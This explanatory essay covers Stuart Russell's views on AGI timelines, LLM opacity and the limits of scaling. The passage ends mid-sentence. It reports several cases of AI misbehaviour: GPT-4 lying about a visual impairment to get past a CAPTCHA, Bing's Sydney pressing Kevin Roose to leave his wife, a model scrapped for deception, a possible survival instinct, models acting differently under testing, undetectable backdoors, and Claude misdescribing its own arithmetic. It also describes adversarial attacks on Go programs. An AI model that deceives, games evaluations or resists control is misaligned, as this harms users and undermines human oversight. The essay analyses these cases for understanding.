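# Stuart Russell on AI timelines and large language models, 2015 to 2026

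## What Russell has said about when general-purpose AI will arrive

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist who has taught at the University of California, Berkeley, since the 1980s. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the most widely used textbook in the field. He is also among the most prominent researchers to warn that people could lose control of the machines the field is trying to build, which he calls general-purpose AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he defined them as "machines that match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension", a definition that does not require consciousness.

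Large language models (LLMs), such as the one behind ChatGPT, are the systems that have done most to change opinion about AGI. An LLM is a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, then adjust to make it useful in conversation. Its parameters are the numbers inside the network that are adjusted during training, not written by hand. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described to the senators had 175 billion. Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, training data and computing power without changing the basic method. Russell doubts that scaling alone will produce AGI, and he comes back to that doubt in nearly everything he has said about timelines, meaning estimates of when AGI will arrive.

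### Before ChatGPT

Russell described his early views in a 2026 interview with the German business daily Handelsblatt. The first edition of the textbook, in 1994, already closed with a chapter on what would happen if AI succeeded. He recalled that any system that could pose a risk seemed very far away then, and he assumed that researchers would find ways to prevent the dangers as they came into view. He changed his mind during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014. The field still had no real road map to AGI, but he could see that one might take shape. This recollection, from more than a decade later, is about a route to AGI and includes no date for its arrival.

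In January 2015 Russell spoke about the future of AI to the World Economic Forum in Davos. In *Artificial intelligence future wows Davos elite*, Carter (2015) reported that Russell described robots that could already do a whole load of laundry, from sorting to folding, and added that this optimistic picture came with a warning.

Russell spoke more fully about timing in 2018, in *Stuart J. Russell*, a chapter of Ford's interview collection *Architects of Intelligence*. Ford asked for a prediction, and Russell declined to give a number. He said the breakthroughs still to come "have nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines". Forecasters have no trend to extend for ideas nobody has had yet, as they do for chip speed or data.

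Ford then asked whether Russell expected AGI in his own lifetime. Russell replied that, when pressed, he would sometimes say "I expect AGI to happen in my children's lifetime". He admitted that this was a hedge, since medical advances might extend that lifetime considerably. He said AGI was not thousands of years away, and probably not hundreds. He thought the remaining work was comparable to a dozen of the conceptual advances of the previous sixty years, and he expected such advances to come quickly because of the money and talent flowing into the field.

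He also described some of what was missing. One gap was language. A machine should be able to read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems for the right reasons. Another was action over long periods. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, looked 20 or 30 moves ahead, but a person typing a paragraph sends tens of millions of commands to the muscles. People manage this by planning in layers, from "write another chapter this afternoon" down to individual movements, and nobody knew how a machine could construct those layers for itself.

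In the preface to *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on keeping control of AI, Russell writes, "We cannot predict exactly how the technology will develop or on what timeline." Further on, however, he gives a timeline of "say eighty years" and calls it "considerably more conservative than that of the typical AI researcher". The economist Robin Hanson quoted both phrases in a review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, and took them to mean that there was still plenty of time and that Russell was asking only for a few people to look into the problem.

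In a much-quoted interview from the same year, Fortson of *The Times* of London asked Russell how long it would be before superintelligent machines arrived, meaning AI far more capable than humans in all areas. Russell answered "in my kid's lifetime". Fortson's next sentence turns this into 70 or 80 years. Those are Fortson's words, but they agree with the number in the book, so the long estimate is fairly attributed to Russell. Russell also told Fortson that he was probably wrong.

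Ford asked Russell about AGI and Fortson asked him about superintelligence, and he gave much the same answer to both. He sees little distance between the two, because a machine that can read with understanding could soon read every book in existence. By the time it matched people at everything, it would already be far ahead of them at many things.

Russell's long estimate did not rule out an early surprise. In *Will AI rule the world?*, an interview about *Human Compatible* for the *Daily Telegraph*, de Quetteville quoted him as saying that "at least half a dozen significant steps" remained before superintelligent machines, but that it could happen "overnight". Russell also said he knew "serious, prominent researchers" who gave the world only five years. He had told Fortson, however, that there would be no big bang, only a steady run of advances. The two remarks are compatible if "overnight"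 describes how an idea arrives and "steady" describes how abilities accumulate, though neither newspaper article makes this distinction. Russell is more careful in the passage of *Human Compatible* that Hanson quotes, where a sudden arrival is possible only if a single conceptual breakthrough is all that is needed.

### Rutherford and Szilard

When people find eighty years reassuring, Russell usually tells them a story from nuclear physics. At a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, someone asked Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, whether people might unlock atomic energy in 25 or 30 years. Rutherford replied that anyone who looked for a source of power there was "talking moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard, a younger physicist, read a report of the speech in *The Times*, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons released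 by one atom split others. Russell told Ford that the prediction had been "never", but the breakthrough came about 16 hours later.

Russell therefore argues that if AGI depends on new ideas, they may arrive without warning even to the best-informed expert, so an honest estimate that AGI is far off does not guarantee that there is much time left. He also considers preparing too early the safer mistake, because it wastes some effort, while preparing too late could be fatal to the species. He told the senators that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy," especially with so much money and intellect at work on the problem.

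The nuclear example is a good argument for preparing early but weak evidence about dates, because one famous error is not enough to show how often experts wrongly call something impossible. AI researchers have also made mistakes in the opposite direction. Russell has quoted the 1957 prediction by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Even in the nuclear case, twelve years passed between Szilard's walk and the bombing of Hiroshima. If AGI needs half a dozen ideas, and then the engineering to combine them, a single breakthrough will not be enough.

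In *If We Succeed*, an essay published in *Daedalus* in spring 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Russell (2022) again denied that general-purpose AI was close. He said it needed "inherently unpredictable" breakthroughs in language understanding, in decision-making over long timescales and in the way learning builds on existing knowledge. He cited John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who said in 1977 that creating it would require 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first, and would take "five to 500 years". He wrote that this "remains true today". A range that wide is almost no forecast, although its near end, counted from 2022, falls in 2027. Russell also reported that the vast majority of AI researchers expected human-level AI within the century, which put his own estimate of eighty years toward the late end of expert opinion.

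### After ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Russell's public tone changed within months. At the end of May, CNN (2023) reported his view that LLMs could bring general-purpose intelligence one step closer. In his Senate testimony in July, he gave no date of his own but discussed other people's predicted dates at far greater length than he had in earlier statements.

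Russell wrote that "every single AI researcher I have spoken to in the last year" felt that AGI was much closer than earlier estimates had suggested. His main example was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which LLMs depend. Hinton had thought AGI was 30 to 50 years away or more, but had lowered his estimate to 5 to 20 years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would not be surprised to see something like AGI within a decade. Russell also cited, at second hand, an unnamed leading researcher who thought AGI was possible at any time "from now onwards".

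These conversations are limited evidence of what the field thinks, because the people who talk to Russell about AGI are unlikely to be typical of it. Russell was also arguing for regulation in his testimony, and short estimates help that case. But he made points that did not help it, too. He told the senators that adding more data and computing power was "unlikely by itself to lead to AGI" and that LLMs were probably only one piece of the puzzle. He listed three missing advances: systems with a consistent internal model of the world, a cumulative approach to learning and discovery, and the ability to plan and manage activity over long periods. He wrote that it was "very difficult" to predict when anyone would find them.

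Hinton, the colleague whose estimate Russell used to convey urgency, has since changed his range again. By November 2026 he expected AI to become more intelligent than humans in three to ten years, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). That range runs from 2029 to 2036, compared with 2028 to 2043 for his 2023 estimate, so the change is mainly that he has ruled out the later dates.

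### The bubble forecast

Russell sounded more worried about AI in a December 2025 interview with *The Times* than he had four years earlier (Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*). When Whitworth asked him in the earlier conversation how worried he was about AI as a threat to human existence, Russell said it was not a "visceral fear" and compared it to his concern about climate change. Asked again in 2025, he said, "It feels quite a lot closer." He was describing how near the danger felt, so it would be a mistake to convert his answer into years.

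In the same interview, Russell said he thought there was a 75 per cent chance that the AI bubble would burst, meaning that investors would lose faith in companies whose spending had outrun anything they could earn. A month later he told Handelsblatt that his gut feeling was a 25 per cent chance that the breakthroughs needed for AGI would come before the bubble burst. In the other 75 per cent of cases, revenue from existing AI would fail to justify the investment, and the companies would be unable to deliver what they had promised. He considered the 25 per cent case in some ways the worse one, because it would bring systems more powerful than humans with no solution to the problem of controlling them.

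This is the closest Russell has come in recent years to giving a probability for AGI, but it has no date. The forecast depends on whether researchers make the necessary breakthroughs before investors lose patience, so a reader who wants a timeline has to assume a year when that patience runs out. If that year is 2028, Russell was giving AGI about a one in four chance of arriving within three years; if it is 2036, the same odds cover a decade. The forecast also omits the possibility that AI short of AGI earns enough to sustain investment, in which case the bubble would not burst even without the breakthroughs.

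Russell told Whitworth that if the bubble burst and the collapse gave researchers another decade, he hoped they would use it to redirect the technology toward safe designs. The phrase "a decade of respite" might suggest that he predicted a ten-year delay, but he did not. He still expected AGI to arrive eventually.

### Statements during 2026

In February 2026 Russell recorded an episode of the *AI Futures* podcast ahead of an international AI summit in India. According to the headline on the summary in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), the world is "several major breakthroughs away from AGI". On the podcast he complained of a "fundamentally impoverished" approach and said scaling had helped to hide its limits. AFP's *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* reported that at the summit later that month he called on governments to pull the brakes on a race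 between technology companies that could wipe out humanity. Taken alone, the podcast might suggest that he was sceptical of AI, and the AFP report that he expected superintelligence at any moment.

From the autumn his public remarks were largely about how existing systems behaved. In October OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed that it was deceptive and departed in other ways from what its developers intended. "I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In mid-November he spoke at a summit in New Delhi, where, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026), he argued that a survival instinct would give AI systems a reason to act against people pre-emptively if they faced a general threat. Twelve days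 later the newspaper's *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) linked the question he had raised in the talk, of who stays in control, to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

In an interview that month with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, summarised in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), Russell warned that open-weight models could become powerful enough within a year to pose a grave threat to security. Anyone can download the parameters of these models, and he feared that users would strip out the safeguards and use them to make biological weapons. This is the shortest time horizon in any of these statements. It concerns the misuse of models that could be dangerous without matching humans in every dimension, so it is not a forecast of AGI.

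### What moved and what did not

The clearest change over these years is that Russell became more urgent. In 2021 he compared his concern to climate change, and by 2026 he saw it as a reason for governments to intervene at once. He also came to rely more on other researchers' estimates. Around the time of *Human Compatible*, he reported that some prominent colleagues were talking of five years, but he also gave his own, much longer estimate of eighty years. In 2023 he reported short estimates from everyone he had spoken to and gave none of his own. His later statements neither repeat the eighty-year estimate nor formally withdraw it. His bubble forecast suggests that it is no longer his best guess, since a one-in-four chance that general-purpose AI arrives before investors lose patience is hard to reconcile with an expected wait of most of a century.

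Russell has remained reluctant to name a year, and for the same reason: he says AGI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. His list of missing ideas has changed slightly. It included understanding language in 2018 and 2022, but by the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was in wide use, he had replaced that with a consistent internal model of the world, "rather than just a text predictor". All three lists include planning over long periods.

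## Russell's claim that nobody understands how language models work

Russell suspects that LLMs lack a consistent model of the world, but he cannot be sure because, he says, nobody knows how they work. When CNN asked him in 2023 whether anything was known about this, he answered, "To a first approximation? No," though he could explain how LLMs are made.

Russell asked CNN's readers to picture a chain-link fence covering 500 square miles, with about a trillion adjustable links. Developers run 20 or 30 trillion words through the network and tweak the links until it is good at predicting the next word. People then judge its answers, which Russell compares to telling a dog it has been good or bad, and each judgement leads to more tweaks. Anyone with a copy of the finished network can read the setting of every link, but nobody can say why those settings together produce a sensible answer.

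Russell told the senators that LLMs are black boxes because people can make so little sense of what they find inside, "not because we cannot examine their internals". He told CNN that publishing the parameters would not help, since the companies do not understand them either and several models are already public. D'Cruze (2023) reported one of his examples, that an LLM can write out a mathematical proof as a Shakespeare sonnet, although its training text probably contains nothing close to that. The article's title, *'We haven't the faintest idea'*, is Russell's answer to how an LLM does this.

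Russell contrasts this with the way researchers built AI for most of its history. They broke intelligence into parts, worked out each part mathematically and put the parts together, much as engineers do in aeronautics. They could usually tell in advance whether a design change would improve performance. A navigation app belongs to this tradition, because computer scientists wrote the procedure that finds a short route. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combines a traditional search through possible moves with neural networks that choose which moves to explore and evaluate the positions. Nobody can fully explain one of those evaluations, but engineers know what each network is for. An LLM also has layers, but engineers did not assign them separate functions.

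The contrast makes the older methods look slightly better than they were. Expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists, attracted heavy investment in the 1980s. Anyone could read their rules, but Russell told CNN that the systems proved too fragile for many of their intended uses.

Developers cannot find a fault in a black box and remove it. In a 2023 interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell said that the best available method for correcting a model was to keep repeating "Bad Dog". OpenAI had announced that its newest model misbehaved 29% less often than the one before. That is an improvement, but an engineer who had found the cause of a fault would hope to reduce it by more than 29%.

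### Does a language model have goals?

Russell is especially concerned that an LLM might have goals nobody knows about. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and other Microsoft researchers published a paper arguing that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence. Russell has said that he asked Bubeck, the lead author, whether the model had internal goals, and that Bubeck replied, "We have no idea." The remark was informal, but Bubeck's team had spent more time with GPT-4 than almost anyone outside OpenAI.

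Russell has a reason to expect language models to have goals. He told the senators that LLM training is a case of imitation learning, in which an AI system learns to copy the behaviour of another intelligent system. The training text records writers' choices of words, and the model learns to reproduce those choices. Writers choose their words for a purpose, such as winning an election, selling a product or persuading someone to marry them. A network will predict a writer's next word better if something inside it represents that purpose.

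Russell therefore expects LLMs to acquire goal-seeking "modes". He compares them to the separate modes that a multilingual model learns for each language, even when its training text mixes the languages. Something in a conversation can switch a mode on, and the model will then tend to choose words that advance that mode's goal. These goals can conflict, because millions of people with different purposes wrote the training text. The same model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

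This argument is weakest where it moves from keeping track of a goal to having one. A novelist can write convincing dialogue for a murderer without wanting to kill anyone, and an LLM might represent a politician's ambitions well enough to continue a speech without itself tending to seek power. Russell's wording allows for this possibility. He told the senators that LLMs "may be forming their own objectives", and he told the World Economic Forum that acquired goals were "a reasonable assumption". The distinction matters less to users, because an LLM that imitates a persuasive writer well can persuade them whether or not it has goals of its own.

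Russell's main example is a conversation from February 2023 between Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, and "Sydney", a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine that ran on a pre-release version of GPT-4. Something Roose typed seemed to activate what Russell calls the "marry me" goal. The chatbot produced page after page about being in love with Roose and why he should leave his wife. Roose tried to change the subject to programming languages and garden rakes. The chatbot gave him advice on buying a rake, then returned to the subject of marriage.

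The return to declarations of love after an interruption is the best evidence for a goal, but it could have a more mundane explanation. An LLM predicts each word from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier output. Once the conversation is full of declarations of love, more of them may be the most likely continuation. Russell told the World Economic Forum that "you could come up with other explanations", although a goal seemed to him the natural one. The transcript is not enough to decide between the two explanations, because the text would be much the same under either.

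Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts and then clearing the chatbot's memory of the exchange. This makes sense if the problem builds up within a conversation, but it would do little about a goal that the model had in every conversation. The Sydney case is therefore poor evidence for lasting hidden aims, though it does show that a major company released a chatbot without foreseeing that it would behave this way.

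Russell gave the World Economic Forum a second example, in which GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out of websites. It hired a person online to solve the test and told them it had a visual impairment. Russell called this deliberate deception and added that GPT-4 had confessed to it when asked. In this example, however, the people who set the task supplied the goal, and the model contributed only the lie.

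### From ignorance to timelines

CNN also asked Russell where current AI stood between the draughts programs of the 1950s and a machine as intelligent as a person. He said again that nobody had the faintest idea, and compared an LLM to a page torn from a book, which displays intelligent words only because an intelligent person wrote them. An LLM does more than the page, but nobody knows where it lies between the page and the person, so forecasters cannot say how far away AGI is. If it is close to the page, it mostly blends text that people have already written, and nearly all the work of creating AGI remains. If it is close to the person, there may be little left to do.

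One objection is that people judge each other's intelligence without knowing how brains work, so they could judge a machine by its results too. Russell replies that people cannot help seeing intelligence behind fluent prose. He adds that an LLM has been trained on thousands of times more text than anyone has read, so an answer that looks original may be a blend of similar ones. Both are good reasons to distrust a casual impression or an old exam. They are weaker reasons to distrust tests made of new problems, and a forecaster can track scores on those tests without knowing how the models produce their answers.

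Not knowing how LLMs work should widen estimates of AI timelines in both directions, and it makes Russell's scepticism about LLMs as uncertain as anyone's optimism. He told senators that ChatGPT had said an elephant is bigger than a cat, and then that neither is bigger than the other. He took this as a sign that ChatGPT was not consulting a coherent model of the world, but conceded that such evidence was anecdotal, because nobody understands how ChatGPT works internally.

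### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

In 2025 CNBC reported a stronger claim from Russell, that we understand these models less than we understand the human brain. The comparison is fair if it refers to accumulated knowledge, since neuroscientists started more than a century earlier, but less fair if it refers to what researchers can find out. Researchers can record every number inside an LLM, change any of them and run the same sentence again, which nobody can do with a brain. Russell acknowledged this advantage in a footnote to his 2023 testimony, where he wrote that researchers had tried to probe LLMs in hundreds of papers, and that the new field of mechanistic interpretability resembled neuroscience but had "more experimental and observational tools available to it".

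The best reply to Russell comes from interpretability research. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, produced particular answers. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to serve several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. Because the graph describes the substitute, they tested it on the real model by suppressing or swapping features and checking whether the output changed as predicted.

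One of the prompts was the sum 36 + 59. A schoolchild adds 6 and 9, carries the 1 and then adds the tens. The model instead estimated the sum and worked out its exact final digit at the same time. For the estimate, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. For the final digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

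The same features were also active outside arithmetic problems. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for adding 6 and 9 helped the model predict the publication year, 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the model was doing addition. This is the kind of causal explanation of an answer that Russell said was missing, and it shows that the model had learned a reusable method as well as memorised sums.

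The researchers then asked the model how it had found 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the textbook method but not the one the tracing had found. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe calculations from the explanations in its training text, and learns to calculate by a separate process. The mismatch also weakens Russell's CAPTCHA example, because GPT-4's account of its reasoning may have been just as inaccurate.

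Another of their results supports part of Russell's argument about goals. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words, such as "rabbit", were active before the second line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. So a network trained to predict one word at a time can represent a target word in advance and write towards it. A rhyme is a very modest goal, and the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

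### What remains unexplained

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model was doing. The substitute network also leaves out the mechanism that moves information between words, so the graphs use the results of that mechanism without explaining them. Anthropic introduced the method to the public as a microscope that shows "a part of what happens". In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about the same research, the company wrote that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Although Anthropic has reason to advertise its progress, this statement is close to Russell's position.

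Anthropic's interpretability research went further in 2026. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed carries short summaries of the papers. In April researchers reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains representations of emotion concepts that causally influence its output. In May they trained Claude to translate its internal states into ordinary language, which could make inspection much quicker if the translations are accurate. The broadest result came in July, when researchers found that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, on top of "a much larger volume of automatic processing". If that is right, a model's reports about itself, even when honest, will leave out most of what happens inside it.

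### Four kinds of understanding

Whether Russell is right depends on what it means to understand a model. If it means knowing how to train one, developers understand LLMs well. Russell slightly understates their knowledge when he describes training as a vast number of small random adjustments. For each batch of text, the training program calculates which way to move every parameter to reduce the error. But developers cannot say beforehand which methods the network will learn, such as the two routes to 95.

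Predicting behaviour is harder, but developers can partly do it without looking inside the model. Tests can measure how often a model gives dangerous advice. The Information reported that OpenAI's tests in October 2026 showed that a model was deceptive, and that OpenAI then scrapped it. Tests are less reliable for situations that nobody thought to include. Russell's group found that an average player could beat supposedly superhuman Go programs with an unusual style of play. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI, so even people who work on prediction are far from solving it.

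Russell's claim is most out of date when applied to explaining a single answer. In 2023 it was nearly true that nobody could do this for a commercial LLM. Since 2025 researchers have sometimes been able to explain short answers to simple prompts and confirm the explanations by experiment. "Nobody understands how they work" is now too strong if it covers these cases, though it is still a reasonable claim about most of what a model does.

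The claim is strongest about guarantees that a model will never do something. Russell told CNN that without knowing how LLMs work, "there's no way to show" that they are safe. Lindsey and colleagues largely agree, calling the gaps in their understanding "unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that powerful AI stays under control. They would count a clean result from their method as only modest evidence of safety, since they could easily have missed a problem. Russell also cited a 2022 paper in which Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed that whoever trains a neural network can plant a backdoor that nobody else can detect. That result is about deliberate sabotage, but it means that inspecting a finished network cannot always rule out hidden behaviour.

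Russell names pharmaceuticals among the risky technologies that governments regulate with reasonable success. Regulators approve drugs on the basis of clinical trials, sometimes before anyone knows how the drugs work. Unlike a drug, a sufficiently capable model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently during the test. If it did, good test results would be weak evidence about its behaviour after release unless researchers could also see why it had behaved well.

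## Why Russell doubts that bigger language models will become generally intelligent

Russell says nobody understands how LLMs work, yet he is fairly confident that making them bigger will not produce AGI. The two positions are compatible because his main argument depends on how engineers build the network, which they do know, and not on what training puts inside it. In 2023 he told the senators that scaling alone was unlikely to be enough, and gave the example of LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from more than a billion light years away. People could build it because physicists had spent centuries adding to each other's work, and Russell knew of no proposal for how LLMs might do anything similar.

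Russell also made an early version of the technical argument in his testimony. An LLM passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces a word, so it cannot stop to deliberate first. In Live Science's 2025 article *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, he said more generally that the basic problem was that all current approaches train "large feedforward circuits". He said these circuits have to be enormous to represent some concepts even roughly, "essentially as a glorified lookup table", so they need vast amounts of data and still have gaps. According to Stellar Moments, by February 2026 he was contrasting circuits with programs, which he called "massively more expressive and capable".

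### Circuits and programs

Data flows through a feedforward circuit once, in one direction, so the circuit does the same amount of computation however hard the question is. A few lines of code can describe a calculation of any length, because a program can repeat an instruction until some condition is met or call itself on a smaller version of the same problem.

A program can add two n-digit numbers one column at a time, starting from the right. In each column, it adds the two digits and any carry, writes down the last digit of the result, and carries the 1 if there is one. It needs rules for only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry, and the same code works for numbers with three digits or three thousand.

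A lookup table that stores every possible sum of two n-digit numbers needs 10²ⁿ entries, counting numbers that start with zeros. That is 100 entries for single digits, a million for three-digit numbers and a trillion for six-digit numbers. A trillion is more than an early ChatGPT's 175 billion parameters or the several hundred billion words in its training text. A system that had memorised part of such a table would be right about the sums it had seen and unreliable on the rest, and its users could not tell which were which. Russell pointed out in 2023 that LLMs still could not add long numbers correctly after millions of examples and hundreds of full explanations.

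However, a circuit can add without using a table, as circuits in every computer chip do. The simplest design for n-digit numbers connects n copies of a one-column adder, each of which passes its carry to the next. Ten-digit numbers therefore need ten copies of a 200-case unit, or 2,000 cases, whereas the table would need 10²⁰. More generally, computer scientists have long known how to convert a program that runs for T steps, on inputs of a given length, into a circuit not much larger than T. The circuit becomes enormous only if the program runs for a very long time, or if the number of layers is limited, as it is in LLMs, which forces steps that would naturally happen in sequence to happen at the same time.

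Parity, the question of whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, is the standard example of how limiting the number of layers can make a problem harder. A program can solve it by reading along the row and flipping a switch at each 1. In the 1980s mathematicians proved that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers needs exponentially more gates as the row gets longer. This proof does not cover neural networks, because an artificial neuron adds up its inputs, and parity is easy for units that can count. A fixed number of layers probably restricts neural networks too, but only on harder problems.

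Russell's claim is therefore true of some concepts and some kinds of circuit. A compact circuit for addition exists, but training may not produce it. The two-part method that Claude 3.5 Haiku used for 36 + 59 is far more compact than a table of whole sums, but it differs from the column method and might not work for long numbers.

### How much data a circuit needs

A system that learns something like a table needs more examples than one that finds the underlying rule, because it has to see examples from all over the table. Russell said in February 2026 that current systems might need four or five billion examples to learn things that a person can learn from four or five. Infinity Compliance's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble* reported that he had "never really bought into this scaling argument" and expected methods based on programs to need far less energy and data.

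The comparison with people is loose, because someone who learns to recognise a new animal from five pictures has already spent years looking at animals, and a trained LLM can also pick up many new patterns from a few examples in a prompt. Even so, training an LLM takes far more text than any person could read. Live Science cited projections that developers will probably use up the available human-written data by the end of the decade. If the extra data has to come from the models' own output, errors in it could accumulate.

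Russell compares the industry to someone who sees a steam generator the size of a living room and keeps enlarging it until it is a power station. His example of a better approach is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its designers built in knowledge of physics and chemistry. But AlphaFold is itself a large trained neural network, so although its success is a good argument for building knowledge into a system, it is only a weak argument for abandoning circuits.

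### The Go experiment

Russell's main evidence for gaps comes from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to defeat KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. Russell, one of the eleven authors, gave guidance and general feedback. KataGo learned by playing against itself and, like AlphaGo, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves.

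The researchers trained an opponent similar in design to KataGo, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters. It started against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. One early opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked that tactic and trained another opponent, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It beat the strongest version of KataGo at every level of search they tried.

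| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

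The opponent plays Go poorly enough that amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned the method from records of the opponent's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone.

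Other people have since repeated the trick against several leading programs. Russell told Live Science that ordinary players can "easily beat" such programs. This slightly overstates the case, because players first have to learn a method that a machine discovered.

The ring fits Russell's argument well. A program can identify a group of any shape by starting from one stone, adding every neighbouring stone of the same colour, and repeating until there are no more to add. A network with a fixed number of layers may learn an approximation instead, and if large rings are rare in its training games, the approximation could easily fail on them. This explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues did not test it directly. They compared the network's activity on a ring and on an almost identical position in which one stone broke the ring. The activity first differed clearly in a few channels of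 layer 26, which helps to locate the fault but does not explain why training produced it.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that the retrained program never lost to the original opponent, but that after some further training the opponent won 92 per cent of games with a slight variation of the same trick. A new opponent won 56 per cent of games against a May 2024 version that had practised on more ring positions, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

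The researchers then put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an opponent looked for a weakness and the program trained against it. The final program could beat all the earlier opponents, but a new one, trained with less than 5 per cent of the program's computing power, still won 81 per cent of games against it at a modest level of search. The researchers also replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which is closer in design to an LLM, and it also lost to attacks that used rings.

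Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, because a program that only plays opponents as strong as itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. The cause would then be the training games, not circuits as such. The vision transformer can't show which explanation is right, since it is also a feedforward circuit. The failed repairs are better evidence for Russell. They gave the program plenty of rings to learn from, and it learned to handle each variety without acquiring the general idea, whereas people can handle all of them with little trouble.

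Playing Go requires much less than general intelligence, and KataGo is an imperfect example of a pure circuit because its search procedure is a program. The experiment does show that search can fail to correct a network's misjudgment of a position, though more search helped.

### A survey of AI researchers

Many AI researchers share Russell's doubts about scaling. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI 2025) published a study of the future of AI research that included a survey of its community. Of the respondents, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current approaches" (quoted in Fortune 2025) was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. The question covered current AI methods in general, although Live Science reported it as being about LLMs.

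The survey had 475 respondents. Of these, 67 per cent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent gave a corporate research laboratory. About a fifth were students. People could skip topics, and just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, while 31 per cent answered those on robots and other physical systems. The 76 per cent figure may therefore be based on answers from far fewer than 475 people, and those with strong opinions about AGI were probably the most likely to answer.

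Such a poll can show that Russell's doubt is common among academic researchers, but not that it is correct. It also doesn't show whether respondents agreed with him about circuits. The closest evidence is that, in the questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons as well as a person. Russell was himself involved in the study. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), he belonged to the panel of 24 researchers that worked on it from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and he co-chaired its chapter on ethics and safety. His role is no reason to doubt the answers, but it means he is not an independent source on them.

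The phrase "current approaches" was also becoming ambiguous. While the panel was working, companies began releasing reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A respondent could have counted these as a current approach or as a departure from it.

### What written steps add

The best theoretical reply to Russell is based on reasoning models. Each time an LLM writes a word, the word is added to the input and the network runs again. Each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, but there can be as many passes as the answer needs, and the written text carries information from one to the next. Russell told the senators that LLMs had no memory "except the output that they write into the context window", but that output is enough to make a loop. To add two ten-digit numbers, a model can write out one column at a time, so that each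 pass has to deal with only one of the 200 cases.

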